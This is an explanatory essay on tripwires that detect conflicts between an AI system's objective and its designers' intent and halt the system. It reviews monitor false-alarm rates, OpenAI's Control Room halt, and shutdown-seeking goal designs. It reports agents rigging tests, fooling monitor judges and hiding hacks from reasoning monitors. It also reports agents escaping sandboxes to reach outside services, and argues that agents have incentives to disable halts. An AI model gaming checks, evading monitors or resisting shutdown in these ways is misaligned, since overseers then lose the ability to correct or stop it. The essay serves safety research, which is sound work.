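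Using a different company's model for the second check may help less than expected. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model while a language-model judge penalized it for reward hacking. The model learned to fool the judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34%. These errors were misses rather than false alarms, but they show that separately built judges can have the same weaknesses.

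A second check can help even when it reviews the same material. Auto mode's second stage gets almost the same prompt as the first and still removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, though it also increases misses. This probably works because the first stage answers with a single word, while the second can reason before answering. But reasoning can't supply a missing fact, and Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information. For the coding agent, a second check could run the finished program on fresh inputs, which would expose a rigged comparison regardless of what the agent believed about its designers.

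If missing a conflict would be catastrophic, designers can instead stop the agent when either check fires. If the two checks' errors are independent, this detects 99.75% of conflicts but raises about 10,400 alarms in 100,000 runs, of which 7% are real.

### Many checks in one run

So far each run has had one check. A tripwire that examines every plan or action has many chances to misfire. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

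1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each of 200 checks has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run has an 18% chance of a needless shutdown. Reducing that to 1% would require a rate of about one false alarm in 20,000 checks. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the chance would be 55%. Anthropic avoids this by letting the session continue after the first block. The agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task, so an isolated false alarm leads to one retry.

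False alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, so they stop slightly fewer harmless runs than independent errors would. Raghav's harmless runs, in which the agent never leaked, had a median of 23 steps. With the probe set to flag 5% of ordinary steps, independent errors would have put at least one false alarm in about 69% of these runs, but only 59% had one. A stricter threshold, which stopped only 5% of the harmless runs, reduced the share of leaking steps that the probe flagged from 82% to 21%. Raghav chose that threshold on the test runs. A threshold chosen on the runs used to train the probe stopped 29% of the harmless test runs, so designers should set theirs on fresh runs.

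The cumulative sum test can ignore an isolated high score, though it also reacts more slowly to a real conflict.

Checking each action against many rules multiplies false alarms in the same way. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models on 23 rules describing hazards such as permanently deleting data. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, eight leading models had false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

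Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold only trades one for the other. One model, Jev 1.14, went from interrupting 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%, while its detection of hazards rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. These results call for some caution because Beno works for a company that is building such a product, and language models wrote the test cases.

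### Unclear and changing intent

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because nobody has told it what the designers want. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Many of the study's tasks were vague. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove old experiment files without saying that it should remove only the user's own.

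The checkers wrongly blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions and approved 54% to 93% of forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could tell the two apart. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that made them forbidden appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions. False blocks fell to 2% to 3%, and wrong approvals to 8% to 26%. This is a best case, because the statements came from the answer key that defined which actions were permitted, and real designers will leave things out.

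Claude Code's checker wrongly blocked 37% of permitted actions in this study and 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's. The two studies tested different versions, but the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic sampled its employees' ordinary work, while this study's tasks all involved cancelling, restarting or deleting things, often under ambiguous instructions. Designers can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and should measure the rate on the work their own agents will do.

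Switching to a stronger checking model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 forbidden actions to 1, but raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions. The model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. That rule is a sensible precaution, but it can make a broken check look excellent if only misses are counted.

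A tripwire can also raise a false alarm when designers change what they want. If they forbid changes to a database's structure in March and request one in June, a tripwire that still uses the March record will stop the agent for doing what they asked.

Some detectors don't respond to the designers' intent. Raghav replayed saved runs in which an agent leaked a secret, changing the rule to permit sharing, and a probe's scores stayed the same. In new runs, when the agent disclosed the secret right after reading it, the probe fired at least 97% of the time, whether or not the rules allowed the disclosure. The probe had learned to predict disclosure, which was also a violation in its training runs.

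In other cases, people can't agree on whether an alarm is false. METR describes a programming task in which agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored within reach, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but it wasn't sure that looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. The conflict score depends on what the agent believes. There is a real conflict if the agent thinks its designers would reject the plan and would accept an honest attempt, even though the plan can't succeed, but there is none if it thinks they supplied the answers for it to use. An evaluator who counts only harmful outcomes would call the alarm false in either case, and would report a higher false-alarm rate for the same tripwire than one who counts real conflicts.

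Unfamiliar plans raise a similar difficulty. The critic in the 2015 discussion feared an AI that refuses to cure ageing because immortality contradicts what it knows about death. Even a tripwire based only on what the designers would accept may have to rely on an uncertain estimate for such a plan. Suppose the system gives a cure for ageing an acceptance estimate of 0.60, because it has little evidence of how people react to such cures, and gives a conventional treatment for the diseases of old age 0.95. If its objective selects the cure, the conflict score is 0.35. A threshold of 0.30 would stop the research, while one of 0.50 would let it continue and still stop the dopamine drip, which scores close to 1.

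The fear would be justified if the system had seen only routine plans when it learned what people accept, and so treated novelty as a reason for rejection. Designers can test for this by including unusual plans that people would welcome among the harmless runs they use to set the threshold.

### Clever solutions and loopholes

People often want an AI because it will find solutions they haven't thought of, so there is a dispute about whether any tripwire can tell such solutions from exploits. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen proposes describing a goal in several overlapping ways, giving the planner only some of the descriptions, and checking its plan against the rest. If the planner is asked for hot coffee on a desk within five minutes, the held-back descriptions include that the house stays quiet, that the number of people in it doesn't change, and that the plan uses the kettle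 and the coffee in the cupboard. A plan that technically delivers the coffee but doesn't fit these descriptions has probably exploited a gap in the goal.

A commenter objected that there is "no principled distinction" between a clever solution and an exploit. Both satisfy the stated goal in a way nobody expected, and people choose the label based on whether they like the result. On this view, a system that blocks exploits will also block good ideas.

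Gillen replied that the distinction is whether the plan exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one. Information about the real goal can reveal whether it does. If the held-back descriptions contain only things people actually want, a clever solution will satisfy them.

Suppose engineers ask an agent to speed up a program, and it replaces a slow calculation with a table of stored answers. This is an excellent solution if the table covers every input that users could ever enter, but it is cheating if the table covers only the inputs in the tests. The code may look almost identical in both cases, so the commenter is right that the plan's structure isn't enough to tell them apart. But Gillen is also right that anyone who knows what the program is for can distinguish the two. METR found that, in practice, telling a clever optimization from a brittle hack often took specialist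 knowledge and a careful reading of the code.

In a follow-up, the commenter separated two kinds of held-back description. Some record what the designers expect a solution to look like, and these rule out unexpected solutions. Others seem redundant because any good solution should satisfy them, so using them to trigger a shutdown is cautious engineering. Gillen agreed, and accepted that the post might have included too many of the first kind. The coffee list contains both. The cupboard requirement is of the first kind, since it would reject a plan that borrowed better coffee from a neighbour. The requirement that no strangers be brought into the house is of the second, since hardly anyone wants a coffee plan that does this.

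The acceptance estimate targets the right thing, which is what the designers would accept rather than what they expect. But it protects good ideas only to the extent that the world model accurately represents what the designers want. Where it doesn't, some good ideas will look like loopholes, and the designers have to decide how many they are willing to lose.

### Ignored and disabled alarms

The earlier calculation assumed that people respond to every alarm the same way, but frequent false alarms change how they respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused an agent's actions while working on coding tasks. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more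 requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and careful engineers may do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk. The programmer Simon Willison notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Permission requests are also an extreme case, because the agent makes them for whole categories of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. But the behaviour of actual users supports the test's result. They approve 97% of requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

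This can make a more sensitive tripwire less effective. In the 100,000-run example, suppose a person reviews each alarm before anything stops. If reviewers facing 5,630 alarms recognize only 5% of the real conflicts among them, like the testers late in a session, they stop 33 of the 700. A stricter check might detect only 60% of conflicts but fire so seldom that reviewers recognize 17% of those it detects, in which case they would stop 71.

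A shutdown can be automatic, but someone still has to decide whether to restart the agent. After a hundred needless shutdowns, that person may restart it without checking what caused the shutdown, or raise the threshold until the shutdowns stop. Gillen warns of a similar temptation to keep reworking the goal until the plan passes. After enough attempts, passing no longer shows that the goal is right.

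The content of an alarm may matter as well as its frequency. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may be because plans need changing more often, but a plan also gives the user something to judge. A tripwire could show the selected plan beside the more acceptable one, which is the comparison the conflict score is based on.

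*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at the transport company Uber. It raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in the team's own benchmark. But a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would have about a 7% chance of the same result, and at Uber it would produce around 100 false alarms a day. Among the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 49% were false and 34% were real problems. The other 17% correctly identified behaviour that turned out to be harmless, mostly because the company's own security staff were testing its defences. Li and colleagues say many of the false alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions.

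Uber's analysts soon received more alerts about exposed passwords and other credentials than they could review. The company added a simple filter that looks for text resembling a credential and blocks it before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 items the filter detected, 206 were real credentials. Nobody can define the designers' intent as precisely as the format of a password, but some conflicts with that intent are nearly as easy to recognize, such as a coding agent rewriting the program that grades it. Designers could give these conflicts a separate alarm that people have reason to trust.

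## Making the system stop when the check fires

After a tripwire detects a conflict, it still has to stop the system. Designers can halt the system from outside by cutting off something it needs to run, or they can give it an objective under which stopping is its best choice. An outside halt works even on a system indifferent to its designers' wishes, as long as the system can't get around the halt. An objective that favours stopping removes the system's reason to try. But the designers have to specify that objective correctly, and if there is a real conflict, they have already specified one objective badly.

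### Cutting off the model's output

OpenAI has built an external system for halting the models it trains and tests. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company keeps its models in sandboxes during research, which are closed environments that limit what the models can reach. A central system, Control Room, tracks the jobs that run models on the company's research computers. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026).

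The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
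4. If Control Room has withdrawn the permission, the software refuses, and the model can't write anything more.

A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after it loses its permission because the system temporarily stores recent permission checks in a cache. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards from 日本時事新聞, notes that the halt doesn't rely on researchers to build a stop function into their own programs. The halt also fails closed, meaning that if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all the requests that depend on it fail until it recovers. This suits a tripwire well, because an agent that disabled the halt would stop itself. However, a breakdown also stops every job that is running normally.

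Failing closed protects only against faults in Control Room itself. If the monitor crashes and never sends a job's number, the job keeps its permission. Designers could fix this by making permissions expire unless the monitor renews them every few seconds, so that a job also loses its permission when the monitor stops responding.

### The time between the alarm and the halt

In practice, the 35 seconds may be a small part of the delay. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't,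 and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

If the alert had triggered a halt that took 35 seconds to complete, the agent would have had access to the chatbot for less than 13 minutes. An instant halt would have shortened that by only 35 seconds. Faster detection and a reliable connection between the alert and the halt would have helped much more.

A large group of agents can still do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A group that size can do about 97 agent-hours of work in that time.

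Cutting off a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop the programs it has already started. Suppose the coding agent has started a script that deletes old test records. The script can finish without further output from the model, so a complete halt also has to end any programs the agent has started and cancel its access to other systems.

A tripwire that compares plans can avoid much of this problem by checking each plan before the agent carries it out. If nothing can start without approval, a slow check delays the work but does no damage. The outside halt then handles conflicts that appear partway through a task, such as when the agent changes its plan after the first attempt fails.

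An outside halt also works only on computers that its owner controls. Stan reports experts' doubts about "kill switches" for this reason. Companies run large models across many data centres, which engineers design to withstand any single failure, and the company may not control all of them. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model ran a copy of itself on another company's computers, the copy's requests would not pass through Control Room.

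### Where to stop and what to do instead of stopping

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing further harm. Whether a halt leads to one depends on the task. A coding agent that edits a copy of a program can stop at any moment, because the original still works. An agent moving customer records to a new database could lose some of them if it stops after deleting them from the old database but before writing them to the new one. Engineers normally prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all.

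A medical system may have to continue some of its work after the check fires. If the happiness machine has already put people on the dopamine drip, stopping abruptly could cause withdrawal, so doctors would need to take over and reduce the dose gradually. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a larger version of this danger, in which people come to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for their survival, and then it shuts down.

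Conitzer wants a powerful AI to stop "gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much". These goals can conflict, since an orderly stop takes time. The planner that caused the alarm shouldn't control the system during that time, because it might finish the plan. A short routine that engineers wrote and tested in advance could instead cancel unfinished transactions or hand a patient over to a doctor.

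Many alarms need a milder response than shutdown. If a coding agent doesn't know whether "clean up" means making a program faster or easier to read, it only needs to ask. OpenAI notes that many safety controls work on individual actions, blocking those the rules forbid and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But these controls become inadequate when a model works on its own for hours or weeks, because the danger may lie in the whole sequence of actions. Persistent models can also keep looking for a way past a block. One OpenAI model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, whereas earlier models had given up.

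Blocking one action therefore works well for a misunderstanding but poorly for a real conflict. If the coding agent's objective still favours rigged tests, its planner will respond to one blocked comparison by searching for another rigged one. Pausing the whole job prevents that search while someone looks at the plan.

A pause costs less than a shutdown, so the alarm can also be more sensitive. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost $20, which made stopping worthwhile above a 1% chance of a real conflict. If an unnecessary pause costs only $2, pausing is worthwhile above about 0.1%. Designers could pause the system on weak evidence and shut it down fully only when a reviewer confirms the conflict or the danger is too urgent to wait for review.

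OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a graded policy for the company's training and testing. Small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first concern. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

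This rule sensibly makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. But the activity can continue while teams investigate, so an hour could pass between the first concern and the pause. A tripwire for a coding agent could pause the work first and let people investigate afterwards, since most programming isn't urgent.

Undoing recent changes is useful if the agent's actions are reversible and someone has kept a record of them outside the agent's control. Engineers can restore a deleted test from a backup, but they can't take back a leaked password. So designers should require approval before irreversible actions even when the conflict score is low.

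### Why a system might resist the halt

A halt can change an agent's plans before anyone uses it. The coding agent can pass 60% of its tests through an honest repair and 100% by rigging the comparison. Suppose it learns that a tripwire stops nine out of ten rigged submissions, and that a stopped submission scores zero. Rigging now has an expected score of 10%, so the honest repair becomes the better plan. If the agent then finds a way to disable the tripwire that works 80% of the time, trying to disable it and then rigging the comparison has an expected score of 82%, because one in ten rigged submissions still gets through when the attempt fails. This beats the honest repair, so the agent has a reason to disable the tripwire even if it doesn't fear being stopped or dislike its designers.

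Almost any objective gives a capable planner some reason to prevent its own shutdown, because a system that is off can't pursue the objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay on because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*Non-Adversarial Principle* derives from this the design rule that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. Designers adding an off switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend it. If the plan is for the AI to search for an escape and fail, the designers have to anticipate every route it might consider, including routes no human would think of. The principle still allows outside barriers as a fallback. Nuclear power plants, for example, have containment shells in case the core melts down, but they are still designed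 and run to prevent a meltdown.

The principle is right about where an outside halt is weakest. A planner strong enough to find solutions its designers missed may also find weaknesses they missed. The September agent found a gap in OpenAI's filter even though, as far as anyone knows, it wasn't especially determined to escape.

But the designers of a tripwire have to allow for getting the objective wrong. A system with the wrong objective may well respond wrongly to its off switch too, since the same training produced both. So the outside halt should work even if the attempt to make the system cooperative fails. The principle is most useful as a guide to how people should react to an alarm. If the system tries to escape, its operators should treat this as proof that one of their basic assumptions was false, and find out which one before they restart it.

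### Gillen's conditional goal

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen tries to make an agent choose to stop when its goal is faulty. The proposal starts from an analogy with overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data in a strange way that fails on new data. Engineers detect overfitting by testing the model on a validation set, which is data held back from training. In Gillen's coffee example, the held-back descriptions serve as a validation set for the goal.

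This requires a goal with more description than the planner needs. For an AI that has to copy a strawberry down to its cells, the designers might describe three kinds of thing:

- **The result:** how the copy looks on camera, its chemistry, its cells, and the absence of changes outside the room.
- **The plan:** how much energy and thinking time it uses, how normal it is, and a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves.
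- **The consequences:** what laboratory comparisons of the two strawberries would show, and no effect on things like the world's population or energy use.

The designers could give the planner everything except the description of the cells, the ban on self-copying machines and the effects on the wider world.

Gillen acknowledges that the method fails if the planner knows about the test, because a clever planner will treat it as an obstacle to get around. The second half of the proposal therefore makes the test part of the agent's goal. It uses a fact-conditional goal, where what the agent wants depends on whether something is true. Gillen's example is "if all swans are white then I want diamonds else knowledge". For a tripwire, the goal is "g if g is correctly specified, else shut down".

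The semi-formal version has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| g | The goal the planner works from | Hot coffee is on the user's desk within five minutes |
| q | The validation goal | The house stays quiet, nobody extra comes in, and spending stays normal |
| WM(p, g) | The world model's prediction of whether plan p achieves goal g | True if the coffee arrives in time |
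| O(WM, g) | The planner, which uses the world model to find a plan for g | A plan for getting coffee |
| h | The statement that g is correctly specified | True if the coffee goal captures what the user wants |
| u | The agent's full goal | g if h is true, otherwise shut down |

The statement h is the same as the correctness assumption. Here, the agent's goal depends on whether the assumption is true, so giving it up changes what the agent tries to do. Ordinary belief revision lacks this step, so an agent can conclude that its objective is wrong and still pursue it.

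Suppose the user asks for coffee:

1. The agent runs O(WM, u) to plan for its full goal. It doesn't know whether h is true, so it doesn't know whether to make coffee or shut down. The best plan begins by finding out.
2. It runs O(WM, g), which asks what the planner would do if hot coffee in five minutes were all that mattered. Suppose the answer is to offer five couriers a large bonus to race to the desk with a cup.
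3. It runs WM(p, q) to check this plan against the validation goal. The plan fails, because it would bring in strangers and cost far too much.
4. The failure is evidence that h is false, so the agent shuts down.

If step 2 had produced a plan to boil the kettle, the plan would have passed the test and the agent would have made the coffee. Gillen has the agent run the test itself because the agent might discover a problem halfway through a plan, too late for a single inspection at the start to catch it.

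The scheme works only if the planner in step 2 has no information about step 3. Its copy of the world model must predict that someone will carry out the plan immediately, with no test in between. Gillen says the scheme depends on this assumption but considers it reasonable, since game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents that have less information than the programs themselves.

Engineers could probably arrange this for a program with a separate world model. It looks much harder for a language model, which may recognize a test from small details of the prompt. One sentence about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less often. Gillen's analysis also assumes a system divides into a planner and a world model, but a language model has no such separate parts to call with different arguments.

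### Why the test has to be honest

The agent must treat h as a fact it can't influence, like something that happened in the past. A numerical example shows why. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that g is correctly specified. Making coffee is worth 1 if h is true and nothing if it is false. Shutting down is worth 2 if h is false and nothing if it is true. If the test is perfectly reliable, the expected values are:

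| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---:|
| Makes coffee without testing | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Shuts down without testing | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Runs an honest test and follows the result | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 |
| Rigs the test to pass and makes coffee | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

Running the test without rigging it nearly doubles the agent's expected value. Rigging it gains the agent nothing, because that changes the result without changing whether g was correctly specified. The agent also shouldn't want to rewrite its goal as plain g, because the rewritten version would make coffee regardless and score only 0.7 by its current goal. Gillen sees this stability as an advantage over designs in which an AI only asks for clarification.

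The calculation changes if the agent believes its actions can make h true or false, because it can then bring about whichever case is worth more. If coffee were worth more than shutdown, the agent would rig the test to make h true and go ahead with a bad plan.

Gillen therefore gives shutdown the higher value, as an "escape valve" in case the designers fail to make h uninfluenceable. With the values above, an agent that can control h prefers to make it false and collect 2, so it rigs the test in favour of shutting down. The designers get a useless agent, which is much better than one that serves its faulty goal. However, the agent might still do something harmful to rig the test.

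### The objection from preference theory

A commenter doubted that an agent could have accurate beliefs and still regard the test result as beyond its influence, because such an agent would know it could tamper with the test. Gillen replied that the agent does know this but doesn't want to tamper. People don't falsify a medical test to get a negative result, because they need the true result to decide what to do next.

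The commenter then offered an argument from preference theory, which assumes that the agent's preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them equally) and transitive (if it values A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it values A at least as much as C). A useful coffee machine must prefer good coffee to mediocre coffee, so it can't value shutdown exactly as much as both.

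If the agent values shutdown as much as mediocre coffee, it must prefer good coffee to shutdown and has a reason to help the plan for good coffee pass the test. If it values shutdown as much as good coffee, it must prefer shutdown to mediocre coffee and has a reason to make the plan for mediocre coffee fail. The commenter proposed giving up completeness, so that the agent has no preference between outcomes in which its plan passes and outcomes in which it fails, but could still prefer good coffee to mediocre coffee.

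Gillen answered that the argument leaves h out of the outcomes. The agent ranks "coffee when g is correct" against "shutdown when g is wrong", not coffee against shutdown in general. It may well prefer one to the other, just as a patient prefers to be healthy, but that gives it no reason to cheat, because cheating doesn't change whether g is correct. Gillen also thinks trying to remove such preferences is unnatural and expects it to create new problems.

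The medical comparison did not convince the commenter. The truth helps a patient because of the patient's own goals, but learning whether its plan passes helps a machine only if the machine already wants what people want.

Gillen's argument is logically stronger. The goal u makes the truth about h valuable to the agent even if g is badly wrong, so the agent doesn't need to care about people. As the numerical example shows, the agent also has no reason to act on a preference about something it can't affect.

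The medical analogy also shows what can go wrong. A pilot who needs a clean result to keep a flying licence has a reason to swap the samples, because he cares about the result and not, like Gillen's patient, about the disease. A real agent might likewise learn to care about whether the test program reports a pass instead of whether g is correct. Its designers couldn't tell the difference from its behaviour as long as it had no opportunity to tamper, because both kinds of agent would run the test and obey the result. Gillen admits that specifying h properly in an advanced AI's world model could be very difficult. The scheme depends on doing so, because the commenter's argument applies in full to an agent that learns the wrong version.

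Another participant pointed out, and Gillen agreed, that a shutdown is useful only if it leads to an institutional response, such as replacing whoever was responsible for the goal and starting again.

### Making shutdown the main goal

Gillen's agent wants to shut down only if its goal is wrong. In Conitzer's shutdown safety valve, the AI's primary goal is always to shut down. Before Conitzer, Jarryd Martin and colleagues explored this idea, followed by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The AI does useful work as a secondary goal while it can't reach the off switch. Alternatively, people could promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job.

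The off switch sits between two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any AI with dangerous abilities can break out of it and reach the switch. The outer sandbox is as strong as engineers can make it. For example, designers who worry about an AI gaining unrestricted internet access could set up a public website that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it. If the AI gets that access, visiting the site is the easiest way to achieve its main goal. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make them easier to solve than manipulating someone would be.

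This removes the usual reason to resist a halt, but it detects dangerous ability instead of a conflict with the designers' intent. A very capable AI would therefore shut itself down even if its objective were perfect. The coding agent could keep rigging its tests if it never found a way out of the inner sandbox.

Designers might combine the two ideas by connecting the off switch to the conflict score. An AI that wanted to be shut down would then have a reason to propose plans its designers would hate. Even if the acceptance estimates were accurate, the alarms would no longer be evidence about the AI's secondary goal. A conflict tripwire is safer if designers make the agent want to stop only when its goal is faulty, as Gillen does.

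Conitzer warns that an AI with the wrong version of the shutdown goal might destroy the world to make sure it stays off, or create other AIs to check that it has really stopped. It might also delay shutting down while it prepares better conditions for it. If the goal is only to press the button, or only to be off, the AI may find a way to do one without the other. Conitzer suggests making the goal "press the button and thereby shut down", which rules this out.

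The AI might not follow its stated goal at all. A language model that learned in training to finish every task could postpone the shutdown until it has completed its secondary goal. It might also waste time on escape attempts, though Conitzer thinks designers can make it best for the AI to give up after a short try. It would help if the AI found any escape route either immediately or never. That would also make the AI less likely to shut down suddenly after people have come to depend on it.

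To show how much has to go right, Conitzer states an informal theorem. It describes an AI by a list of its abilities and makes four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will test an AI between that level and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
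4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and ended the effort. The proof is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. They require that designers anticipate every dangerous ability, that progress not jump past the warning level, and that the AI has learned the right goal.

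The fourth assumption is about people. Conitzer worries that they will keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI does its job instead of shutting down. The September incident is a partial test of how a developer behaves after a warning, although that agent wasn't trying to shut itself down. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved, and it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It then added two independent layers of network blocking and resumed the paused work. OpenAI did study the failure before continuing, as Conitzer recommends, but that falls well short of the fourth assumption.

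## How a real conflict can go undetected

Even a shutdown mechanism that works perfectly is useless if the check for conflict never triggers it. The system may not use what it knows about its designers, or its belief about what they intended may drift until that belief matches its objective. Training may change the system's reasoning or activations so that the check no longer interprets them correctly. A capable system might even change what its designers want. Most of these failures don't require the system to be devious.

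### Missing and unused knowledge

If a coding agent has never learned that people object to rigged tests, the tripwire has nothing to detect. The agent may also know that its designers hate rigged tests but not realize that accepting any answer within 50% of the right one amounts to rigging. It then gives a plan to accept such answers a high acceptance estimate, although it knows the principle that the plan violates.

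Asking about an action's consequences, as well as whether people would approve of it, would catch some of these cases. The agent can answer a factual question, such as whether a test would still fail if the program were broken, without knowing what people count as rigging.

An agent can also know what its designers wanted and never check its plan against that knowledge. When Beigi and colleagues questioned their coding model directly, it described many exploits that it had left out of its written reasoning. The best remedy is a separate program that asks the agent whether each plan conflicts with its designers' wishes, because an agent that doesn't think to make this comparison can't be relied on to start the check itself.

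### When the belief moves

Training on a faulty reward could convince the coding agent that its designers approve of rigged tests, which would reduce its conflict score to zero.

The best record of such beliefs over time comes from a coding model that Beigi and colleagues followed through training. It mostly shows the opposite trend, with the model increasingly acknowledging that its hacks were wrong. They examined the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacked programs. At step 40, the model called the programs correct solutions in 82% of this reasoning and acknowledged that they were wrong in 11%. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. In one case, the program returned an object that counts as equal to anything. The model first presented this as a way to guarantee the right answer, then doubted whether it counted as a solution. Finally, it stated that the program didn't solve the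 problem but submitted it anyway because it would pass the tests.

The conflict is least visible early in training. A tripwire that relied on the model's judgment at step 40 would have missed most of the hacks. Fortunately, sustained hacking began only around step 164, when the model was much more likely to report what was wrong.

Beigi and colleagues describe the early reasoning as rationalization, but the model may not yet have learned to judge the programs, in which case there was no conflict to detect. Their figures start at step 40, so they don't show whether the model would have rejected the same programs before training began.

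Either way, acceptance estimates computed from an early saved copy of the world model may be inaccurate, even though the copy is safe from later corruption. In this case, the version that hacked the most was also the best at recognizing hacks. Designers should therefore test several saved versions on plans that people have already judged, and keep the most accurate one instead of the earliest.

Training can also move a model's beliefs the wrong way. The Llama model in *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, became more favourable toward reward hacking after training on synthetic documents. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the risk. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a training stage that made the language model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. An automated judge found signs of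 such flattery in less than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the answers that training discouraged. A change in a model's beliefs about its designers might be even harder to trace than this change in behaviour.

### Reasoning that sounds aligned

A system can also keep an accurate belief about what people want, write it down, and do something else. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, produced this behaviour in three openly available models by training them with a reward that didn't match the stated task. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with a reward that did match.

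A monitoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task's intent, the prompt and the trained model's reasoning, but not its final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the intended task. The score in the table is the share of the wrongly trained copy's runs that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of the other copy's runs that it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags each run with 50% probability averages 0.25.

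| Intended task | What the faulty reward favoured | Hack rate after training | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 |
| Rate two equally good answers equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 93–100% | 0.02 |
| Pass every test of a program | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to assess.

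The training didn't use a monitor, so the models had no incentive to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mainly reasons about its prompt while its output adapts to the reward. A more capable monitor helped only a little, because the necessary information often wasn't in the reasoning.

A tripwire could have caught the conflict in the word-limit result, because the models stated their designers' intent correctly and counting the words would have revealed the conflict. The monitor missed it because it had access only to the reasoning. A tripwire should compare the stated intent with the finished work. The biased ratings are harder to catch, since a single unfair score can pass for an honest opinion. Designers would have to swap the names on the two answers and check whether the higher score went to the same name again.

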